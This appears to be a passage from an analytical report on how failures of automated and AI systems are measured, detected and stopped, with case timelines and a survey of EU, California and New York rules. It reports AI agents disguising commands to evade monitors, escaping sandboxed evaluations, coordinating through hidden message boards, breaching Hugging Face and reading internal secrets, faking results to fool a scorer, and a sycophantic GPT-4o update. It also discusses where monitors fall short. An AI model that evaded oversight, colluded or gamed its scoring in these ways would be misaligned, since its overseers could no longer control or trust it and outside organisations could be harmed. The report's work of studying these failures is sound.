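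The reports also need careful reading because the operators write them. Jang had a language model read the written accounts and decide which vehicle hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model's answer matched in only seven. Jang attributes this to the way operators describe their crashes. Towing can also be a misleading sign of damage. The reports list 791 crashes after which only the automated car needed towing and 159 after which the other vehicle did, because companies collect any car that can't resume driving by itself, however slight the damage.

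### The people behind a driverless car

The crash rate is for cars that can get help from people. In an unclear situation, a Waymo car can send a question to a remote assistant and may accept or reject the advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. A message typically takes 150 milliseconds each way if the assistant is in the United States and 250 if the assistant is abroad, not including the time the assistant needs to think.

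How often the cars ask for help is unknown. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, records that he asked seven companies in February 2026 and that all seven refused to answer. The staffing figures hardly narrow down the rate. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week, so if each question took a minute, 70 people could answer one for every six miles driven. The cars may ask far less often than that.

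Nobody outside Waymo can tell how its cars would perform without help from remote human assistants, for example if a mobile network failed. Several companies told US Senator Ed Markey that a car which can't reach an assistant will usually pull over, but the published crash rates don't measure this separately. Assistants also make mistakes. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US accident investigators, describes an assistant who wrongly told a waiting car that a school bus had no active signals, after which the car drove past the bus. There was no crash, so Waymo's crash rates don't include this dangerous error.

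### How long agents work and when people step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the largest public record of how people supervise software agents. The company analyzed millions of interactions with its programming agent Claude Code and with agents that customers had built on its models.

Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds between receiving an instruction and stopping. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise did not jump when new models appeared, so Anthropic believes that users' trust and more ambitious tasks contributed, along with better models.

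By default, Claude Code asks permission before each action, but users can let it proceed without asking. New users did this in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did it in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of working periods compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversaw the system, but had moved from approving each step to watching and intervening.

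That is plausible, but the comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone among them who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have worked differently from the start. The approval figure also counts sessions in which Claude Code never asked for approval, so it doesn't show how often people said yes when asked. Without that rate, one can't judge whether they read the requests or approved them without reading.

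Records of interruptions, too, include only problems that someone noticed, so they would omit a silent defect like those in the programming experiment if the user missed it. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing information or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17%).

Anthropic examined almost a million individual actions by its customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Human involvement fell from 87% of actions in the simplest tasks to 67% in the most complex. Claude made these classifications and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the figures for human involvement as upper limits. The company also can't tell whether an action was real or part of a test, or whether the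 customer had further checks later in the process.

### OpenAI's watch on its own agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its employees use. A language model, at that time GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads what each agent saw and did, along with its written reasoning. This monitoring covers 99.9% of the agents' traffic, and people review the more serious cases within 30 minutes. Agents had disguised commands to get them past monitors, called other copies of themselves to avoid restrictions, and tried to upload files to the public internet.

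IT Brief Australia reports the results of the first five months, which covered tens of millions of trajectories (complete records of an agent's work):

| Severity | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Highest, such as coherent scheming against the company | None outside tests |
| Moderate | About 1,000, many of them deliberate tests by employees |

If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, moderate alerts came from no more than one trajectory in 20,000. This is not a failure rate, because it leaves out any failures the monitor missed. It also leaves out the 0.1% of traffic that the monitor didn't cover, which comes mainly from unusual set-ups on employees' own machines. At 20 million trajectories, that is about 20,000, far more than the number of moderate alerts.

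As one check for missed cases, OpenAI says the monitor had flagged everything that employees reported on their own. How much this proves depends on the number of reports. A monitor that catches only three quarters of such cases would have a 6% chance of flagging all of them if there were ten reports, and almost no chance if there were 100. Employees also tend to notice the obvious cases, which are the easiest for a monitor to catch.

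Half an hour is quick for a human review but slow for stopping an agent, because the shop's faulty refund agent would pay out €36,000 in that time. OpenAI hopes to make the monitor fast enough to check actions before they happen. Five quiet months are also weak evidence about later models and other tasks, as the incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face showed later that year.

### Collected incidents and surveys of firms

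METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has gathered cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder, its Frontier Risk Report appeared in May 2026 with 44 incidents, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* explains where they came from:

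| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of the companies' models | 18 |
| Anthropic's published safety reports | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

The collection is good evidence that such behaviour happens, and most of the published cases probably occurred in real use. In 25 incidents the agent went beyond its task and tried to hide something, and in five the user might have missed the deception even after looking more closely.

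METR's table of incidents can't show how common the behaviour is, because nobody counted the tasks in which agents behaved well. METR also selected the incidents it included. It found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and kept the 18 incidents that seemed most interesting after a quick review. For the 24 public incidents, it had a language model search public documents and included only those with enough detail. Anthropic accounts for 21 of the 24, but that may mean only that it publishes more, and a company could look safer in such a table by publishing less.

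METR observes that no agent in the collection disabled a monitor or erased its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident. But an agent that did erase the evidence would be much less likely to end up in the collection. METR also says it can't rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

Surveys of firms are even weaker evidence. DSG describes one by Cequence, which sells security software. It asked 202 technology and security leaders about their AI agents. Sixty-five percent said that agents had "already acted outside their intended scope", and 29% reported a measurable impact on the organization. Acting outside scope could mean anything from opening an unneeded file to deleting a database. Firms that monitor their agents closely are also more likely to have noticed such actions.

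The survey also counts firms rather than actions, so its headline figure is equally compatible with extremely well-behaved agents and with agents that misbehave every day. If each firm's agents had taken a million actions, a one-in-a-million chance of misbehaviour per action would be enough to produce roughly that figure. Other surveys have headline figures that don't count misbehaviour. *1.5 Million Enterprise AI Agents At Risk of 'Going Rogue'*, by Quinn, reports a poll of 750 technology executives by the software company Gravitee. The 1.5 million is an estimate of how many agents lack security oversight.

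### When the system changes during the count

Waymo took years to collect its 271 million miles and changed the cars' software many times in that period. It pools the miles from all versions because splitting them would leave too few crashes for each version. The pooled record shows whether the service has been safer than human drivers so far, but it doesn't separately measure the safety of the latest version, which is the one passengers ride with now.

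Suppose earlier versions of a driving system covered 250 million miles with 0.6 injury crashes per million, and a new version then covers 20 million miles with twice that crash rate. The pooled rate rises only to 0.64, still far below the benchmark of 3.77. A separate count for the new version would show 24 injury crashes in about five weeks instead of the expected 12, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. Waymo says it evaluates each release separately before using it, but its public crash comparison doesn't separate results by release.

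The users and the measuring instruments change too. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, which may be why the longest working periods became shorter. If OpenAI gives its monitor a better model, alerts may rise even if the agents behave as before. In 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some very minor crashes, so a later fall in the raw count doesn't necessarily mean that cars became safer. An operator can limit the confusion by recording the version of the system, the monitor and the reporting rule with every entry, and by running the old and new monitors on the same traffic for a few weeks before switching.

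## How long detection and response took in real failures

Counts of failures seldom say how long each failure lasted. A few cases have detailed public timelines, and they reveal a gap in the simple time budget. The budget treats the alarm as a single moment after which somebody responds, but in real failures, weeks can pass between the first sign of trouble and the moment when anyone decides to stop it. Five times are therefore useful for each case:

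- Start: the harmful behaviour begins.
- First signal: some evidence of it reaches a person or a monitor.
- Recognition: a person or an automatic mechanism treats it as something to stop.
- Stop: the harmful activity ends.
- Harm: the first serious damage occurs.

### Two failures of automated trading

Two failures on US stock markets involved no deep learning, but regulators reconstructed both in detail. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, share prices plunged within minutes and then mostly recovered. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at a target rate of 9% of the market's trading volume over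 the previous minute, regardless of price. When other automated traders began rapidly passing contracts back and forth, volume rose, so the program sold faster.

At 2:45:28, after the price had fallen by more than 5% in four and a half minutes, the exchange's computers automatically paused trading in these futures for five seconds. The pause gave buyers time to come back. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise, even though the fund's program kept selling until 2:51.

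It also covered only the futures. Many trading firms' systems had stopped by themselves so that staff could check what was happening. This was a sensible safe state for each firm, but together the stops left very few buyers for individual shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level, some at a cent a share. The exchanges later cancelled such trades, which undid much of the damage. (US prosecutors later also blamed a trader in London who had placed fake orders, but that doesn't change these times.)

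Knight Capital, a brokerage firm, had no automatic way to stop its order system when it failed on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order, a technician had forgotten to copy new code to one of eight servers, and that server ran an obsolete function instead. After the market opened at 9:30, the system turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

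Starting at 8:01, before any harm was done, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with the obsolete function. These emails were the first signal, but they weren't designed as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Once trading went wrong, Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the system was still running. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made the failure worse because those servers then ran the obsolete function too.

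A simple limit that blocked orders would have worked far faster than any diagnosis. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The firm ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. At the average rate they built up, they would have reached $2 million in less than a second.

### The update that flattered users

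Failures can take longer to recognize when there is no obvious way to measure the damage. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, including when they were angry or about to do something rash.

According to OpenAI's May 2025 account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company had concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. The full response was complete about five days after the release began.

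There was a warning sign before this release too, as some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the new version anyway because the standard tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. No test before release measured sycophancy, and the trial was a poor way to detect it because users who like being flattered will tend to rate a flattering model highly.

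### Two months of early signals

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. The agents ran in isolated environments, with some of the usual safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. Some agents got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the times below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and are in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC).

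The trouble began two months earlier, during training. At 17:06 on 12 May, an agent that was missing a file left a note in an internal service, asking any other agent to upload it. The agents were not supposed to communicate, but others found the note and left their own, turning the service into a message board. By 26 May, agents had also gained internet access, which was forbidden. Around that time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed some of the forbidden access.

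On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

It ran until the agents' activity overloaded the shared service late on 4 July. After an alert the next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the service. They took it offline, closed the route the agents had used, and had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 on 6 July. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

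That repair was fast, but the responders treated the incident as a fault in one service. The leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant that agents were cooperating. At 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet again. By that afternoon they had a new message board.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) later found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI (2026) first said that the models had been looking for the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that most agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to find out how the automatic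 scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The attack gained the agents nothing. They thought the scorer would check how they had found each answer, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version did not. A forecast based on what would actually raise their scores would not have predicted the attack.

### Nine days to make the connection

The agents first obtained confidential information from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 on 11 July. Twenty-six minutes later, working credentials were on the message board, where any agent that read it could use them. At 16:07, an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time. In under 13 hours, the agents went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of linked computers).

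OpenAI did not stop this attack. Many of the agents' runs, including those of the main coordinators, ended early on 12 July for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July.

Hugging Face had also received signals. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a language model helped the company pick out the attack from the daily noise of security data. But the security company Anzenna, summarizing Hugging Face's later technical timeline, reports that the system gave the alert too low a priority to call the on-call staff. The intruder spent about two and a half days inside, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

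Weekend staffing may have contributed to the delays. The alarm of 27 June, the overload and response of 4–5 July, the spread through Hugging Face and the final alarm of 19 July all fell on weekends, when fewer people may have been working but agents work at their usual speed. Neither company has said that a shortage of staff caused the delays, and the four weekends could be a coincidence.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether any of OpenAI's data was affected. At 12:03 on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's internal systems, which agents were also attacking. Responders began stopping the evaluations at 17:37.

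During those five and a half hours, the agents gained access to a store of internal secrets, and by 14:43 they had read 956 of them, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alarm.

On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because an attacker had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). This reply was the final clue that led OpenAI to realize, nine days after the first theft of data, that the attacker was probably its own agents.

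### Missing signals and ignored signals

The table measures each case from its start. The OpenAI incident has three rows because it contained three failures with different clocks.

| Case and start | First signal | Recognition | Stop | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash: fund starts selling | About 9 min | 13 min 28 s, automatic | Futures pause at once; share prices recover by about 28 min | Extreme share trades between 8 and 28 min |
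| Knight Capital: market opens | 89 min before the start | During the 45 min | About 45 min | Losses of about $10 million a minute |
| GPT-4o update: release begins | Before the start | About 3 days | About 5 days | No agreed measure |
| OpenAI message board: first post | About 14 days | 68 days | From 68 days | 59 days (Hugging Face data taken) |
| Hugging Face intrusion: first data taken | For OpenAI, 5 days | For OpenAI, 9 days | About 2 days, by Hugging Face | 26 min (credentials shared); several clusters the next day |
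| Attack inside OpenAI: alarm of 19 July | 0 | Within 5 h 34 min | From 5 h 34 min | 2 h 40 min (secrets read) |

In some cases a signal was missing. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. It had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it was not running them on these cybersecurity evaluations. Nothing at OpenAI raised an alarm during the Hugging Face intrusion. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company did not know about the breach until a week later.

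But more often, a person or an automated system had noticed the problem, and the warning didn't prevent the failure. Knight's emails went unread, and OpenAI released GPT-4o despite the testers' doubts. The team saw the message board in late May, more than six weeks before the intrusion into Hugging Face, and the alarm of 27 June came two weeks before it. Even the response of 5 July came more than five days before the intrusion, about ten times as long as the agents later needed to spread through Hugging Face's clusters.

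A missing signal requires a new monitor or running an existing one in more places, but an ignored signal requires a rule about who must be told and what they must then do. A better detector would not have changed the decision of 27 June, because the detector had worked and the responders had correctly traced the activity to the agents.

Their decision is easier to understand given what ExploitGym tests. It asks agents to attack software, so activity that looks like an attack is normal there, and staff who stopped every suspicious-looking evaluation would finish very few. The message board was a better clue, because agents meant to work alone had no legitimate reason to have one. OpenAI's technical report says that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its shorter account, published the same day, uses "should" instead of "could". "Should" fits the evidence better,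 at least for the message board.

### What hindsight does to a monitor

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of written reasoning to these evaluations. It says its present system would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been enough time, because even if staff had taken as long to begin stopping the runs as they did on 19 July, they would have begun more than 18 hours before the breach.

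The finding is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But during its investigation, OpenAI had already improved its monitors' ability to recognize the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. Success on the same incident is therefore weak evidence of how well the monitor would detect a different kind of failure, such as an agent quietly corrupting research data.

OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate for the result. Wijk and colleagues report that the company launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. If there were 20,000 and the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would raise 200 false alarms, which would take 100 hours to examine at half an hour each. The staff on duty would have had to find the real alarm among these without the hindsight that investigators have.

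A third weakness is that these agents seemed to make little effort to hide their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues found this even though many of the agents planned to doctor the records of their actions to fool the scorer. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked results, all of them in small, obvious tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its monitors read. That is compatible with faked results, because a log can accurately record a false result. A monitor that reads the reasoning would have been very useful here, but it would help less with a model whose reasoning leaves out its plans.

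A page to the security team counts as recognizing a failure only if the team decides to act. The 27 June alarm also reached people.

### Thirty minutes against thirteen hours

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, such as a probable breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

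On 27 June, the evaluation continued unless somebody saw a reason to stop it, whereas the new rule requires a pause unless somebody can show that the alarm is wrong. The responders that day had found that the activity was real, so the new rule would have required them to pause the evaluation if the alarm had counted as serious enough. An alarm about network activity might not have, because the evaluation was full of simulated attacks.

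If both periods run to their limit, the pause comes an hour after the monitor picks up the activity. The agents took much longer, just under 13 hours, to spread across Hugging Face's clusters. The first command on a Hugging Face server ran at 16:07. If the monitor had picked it up immediately, the rule would have required a pause by 17:07. If that pause had taken effect at once, it would have come about 50 minutes before the first confirmed spread to several machines, which was at 17:58 according to OpenAI's timeline.

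An alarm went off at 12:03 on 19 July. A pause 30 minutes later would have come more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets.

But a 13-hour limit is too long to prevent some of the damage. The agents shared the first working credentials 26 minutes after they first got data out of Hugging Face, so even a half-hour response would have been too late. People could have prevented this only by acting on an earlier signal, such as the renewed internet access three days before. For a failure with no earlier signal, the stop would have to be automatic.

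OpenAI is working on two kinds of automatic stop. The first would end an evaluation if the people it pages do not respond within a short time. This would help when an alert goes unread, as Knight's emails did, but it would have made no difference on 27 June, when staff responded and chose to continue. The second, which is the company's long-term goal, is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. It could stop an attack in minutes or seconds, but it would also act on false alarms without asking anyone, so it needs a much more accurate monitor than a system that only pages people.

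An unnecessary pause wastes computing time and delays research, which is much less harmful than an unnecessary stop in an ambulance service. OpenAI can therefore use a rather sensitive trigger. The monitoring itself uses more computing power, roughly 20% of what it takes to run the monitored models. OpenAI requires it for all training by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

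The company also needs to be able to stop every system it intends to shut down. After the July incident, it reported shutting down all work with the family of models behind the attack by 23 July. It then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. It is now building a tool that can halt evaluations across the company by type of task or agent.

### What outsiders were able to check

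Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. Their investigation supports much of OpenAI's account of 7–13 July. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them. After accounting for gaps in many of the transcripts, they estimated that the transcripts covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the main board during that week.

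OpenAI set the scope of the investigation. It chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and excluded its response, its safeguards and the later attack on its own systems. Nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

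The three-person team had far too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The analysis agents made errors that the team did not notice for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model lied to them, but say they can't rule it out.

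Critics object mainly to the terms. Fortune (2026) reports that the policy researcher Peter Wildeford thought they made a truly independent investigation impossible. He compared it to investigating a plane crash after someone has destroyed the wreckage, with only days to read the records. A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), citing The New York Times, accuses OpenAI of dictating the terms and allowing data from only one week. The one-week figure is roughly right for the transcripts, although the formal period was longer.

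The criticism is strong on timing, because the investigators could check how fast the agents moved but not how fast OpenAI reacted. The late-May observation, the decision of 27 June and the five and a half hours on 19 July all rest on OpenAI's own account. These admissions are more believable because they are embarrassing, but the company could have left out others. Fortune describes another message board, which OpenAI's agents ran on a German wiki and the company had apparently not disclosed, so the list of early signals may be incomplete.

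Hugging Face's record is better evidence for the middle of the timeline because it comes from the other side of the attack. It dates the campaign to between 9 and 13 July, which matches OpenAI's dates.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations. Anthropic's review covered 141,006 evaluation runs, and more cases followed in October.

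A search on that scale can find failures that spot checks would almost certainly miss. If only one of the 141,006 runs had gone wrong, a random sample of 1,000 would have had a 0.7% chance of including it. But searching old records shows how often failures happened only after it is too late to stop them.

In one of Anthropic's cases, a software package was removed after about 90 minutes. That is much shorter than OpenAI's nine days, but still half an hour longer than the two periods in OpenAI's new rule. Removing a package also doesn't delete any copies that people have already downloaded.

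Affected organizations had noticed nothing. Hugging Face could cut off its intruder within days because it had its own monitoring, and its public announcement and cancelled credentials then helped OpenAI identify the source. An organization that doesn't detect a break-in can't respond until the developer finds the evidence and tells it.

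## What laws and standards require

A law can require a developer to tell others about a break-in like that. It can also limit how often a system may fail, require a way to stop the system, or set rules for how its developer works.

| What the rule fixes | Example | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A failure rate | Airliner systems: each kind of catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion flight hours | In force |
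| A response | UN Regulation No. 157: the car stops itself if the driver does not take over | In force |
| A response | EU AI Act, Article 14: people must be able to stop the system | Applies from December 2027 at the earliest |
| A report | California's SB 53: within 15 days | In force |
| A report | New York's RAISE Act: within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| A process | EU AI Act, Article 9: risk management and testing | Applies from December 2027 at the earliest |
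| A process | ISO/PAS 8800: safety work on AI in cars | Published, voluntary |

The only failure rate in the table is for aircraft systems, and regulators set it long before anyone proposed building them with neural networks.

### Thresholds that the provider chooses

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or access to essential services. The refund shop's agent would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that sends out ambulances would, because the Act lists emergency dispatch.

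Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must also test the system, before selling it, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. For ambulance dispatch, the metric could be the share of life-threatening calls the system ranks as minor, and the threshold could be one in 1,000.

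The provider has to choose the threshold before testing, so it can't simply declare whatever result it gets good enough. But the Act gives no number, so a competitor could choose one in 50 and argue that this was appropriate too. A system can also meet a threshold for the average while failing in a predictable way. If one life-threatening call in 2,000 comes from a speaker of a particular dialect, a system could get every one of those calls wrong and still meet the threshold of one in 1,000.

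Since the Act was a draft, lawyers have argued over how a provider should decide which risks are acceptable. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* compared the Commission's original wording of Article 9 with the Council's and Parliament's proposed amendments, and looked for principles, such as reasonableness, for deciding how much risk management is enough. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* analyzes the final text and proposes matching the duties of oversight and robustness to different risk scenarios. That is sensible, but someone must still decide how much risk is acceptable.

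According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", and the provider must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. The declared figure will normally be an average, which is of limited use to a dispatcher judging a single call. Article 13 is more helpful because it also requires the instructions to describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could change the accuracy. A provider that knows the system does badly on noisy calls must say so, and the dispatcher can then take those calls herself.

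High-risk systems must also perform "consistently" throughout their lifecycle. This could mean that accuracy must not decline over the years, or that the same call must get the same ranking each time, and a system can do one without the other. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in Article 15's robustness and cybersecurity provisions. The article leaves measurement to future work, since the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

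None of these duties applies yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, an amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties were due to start. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices. Some systems already on the market have a grace period, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

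### A stop button without a time limit

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseers must be able to ignore or reverse an output, and to halt the system "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or something similar.

The article sets no limit on how long the stop may take or how soon anyone must notice that it is needed. A button that works in four seconds does little good if its operator checks the system once an hour. Simply halting an ambulance dispatch system would not leave it in a safe state.

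The design must also help overseers remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough to prevent it. The programmers missed 61% of silent defects even though their instructions had told them that the tests covered only basic functions.

For systems that identify people remotely, such as by face recognition, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each reviewer independently caught 39% of errors, two would catch 1 − 0.61², or about 63%. But two people looking at the same convincing photograph are unlikely to make independent mistakes, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

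### Deadlines that start when somebody notices

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act place similar duties on developers of the most advanced models.

| Rule | Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Most serious incidents | 15 days |
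| EU, Article 73 | A death | 10 days |
| EU, Article 73 | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

The five-day limit comes from a reporting template described in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. Its effect for now is unclear because it covers only high-risk systems, and the other rules for those systems start later.

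California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and New York's signed the RAISE Act on 19 December, as Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. New York then amended its law in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two now require identical safety frameworks, which are published accounts of how a developer manages catastrophic risks. Their deadlines still differ, and so do their triggers. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explains that California requires a report only once an incident has definitely happened, while New York's 72 hours also apply when a company reasonably believes that one has. The New York trigger is better for slow investigations, in which a company can suspect for weeks what it can't yet prove. (California has a separate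 limit of 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.)

All these deadlines start when the company becomes aware of the incident, or at least has reason to believe it happened, so they don't limit how long detection can take. OpenAI worked out on 20 July 2026 that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and announced it the next day. If the announcement had been a formal report, it would have met every deadline in the table, even though the agents had first taken data nine days earlier. A company with poor monitoring may have less to report, because it becomes aware of fewer incidents.

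The deadlines are also far too long to limit the damage from a fast failure. If the refund shop had to report its faulty agent within 72 hours and did nothing else, the agent would pay out another €5.2 million in that time. After a report, the authorities have seven days to take appropriate measures under Article 73, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*.

Incident reports could be more useful if they recorded when a failure began, when somebody first noticed it and when it stopped. IRMI's list of what New York's reporting form must ask for does not include these times. It includes the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. With the three times, regulators could compare detection delays and response times between companies, which is now possible only for the few failures with a public timeline.

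Some failures don't meet the legal definitions of an incident. SB 53 treats loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported an injury from the attack on Hugging Face. It also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI could therefore reasonably have argued that it had nothing to report.

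SB 53 can affect response times indirectly. A large developer's safety framework must explain how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the state can seek a penalty if the developer breaks its own framework. If OpenAI included its rule about alerts within 30 minutes in its framework, missing that limit could become a legal violation. The risk of a penalty also gives a cautious company a reason to promise as little as possible.

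### Failure rates for hardware, processes for software

Aviation rules limit each kind of catastrophic failure to once in a billion flight hours, and engineers can show partly by calculation that a design meets this limit. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. The calculation doesn't work for software, which doesn't wear out and makes the same mistake every time the same circumstances arise, so two copies of a faulty program will fail together. Regulators therefore set no failure rate for aircraft software and instead require a development process that gets stricter as the possible consequences of failure get worse.

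The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is extending this approach to machine learning, calling it learning assurance. Developers have to define the operating conditions, show that the training data cover them, and provide evidence that the model performs well on new data from the same conditions. In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI, which cover systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It left more autonomous systems for later.

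The car safety standard ISO 26262 limits random hardware failures in the most safety-critical functions to about one per 100 million hours, but for software it specifies development methods rather than a failure rate. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds requirements for AI. A manufacturer has to derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage its data as carefully as its code, and write an assurance argument, a structured case that the remaining risk is acceptable. The specification doesn't set a limit on how often a pedestrian detector may miss a pedestrian.

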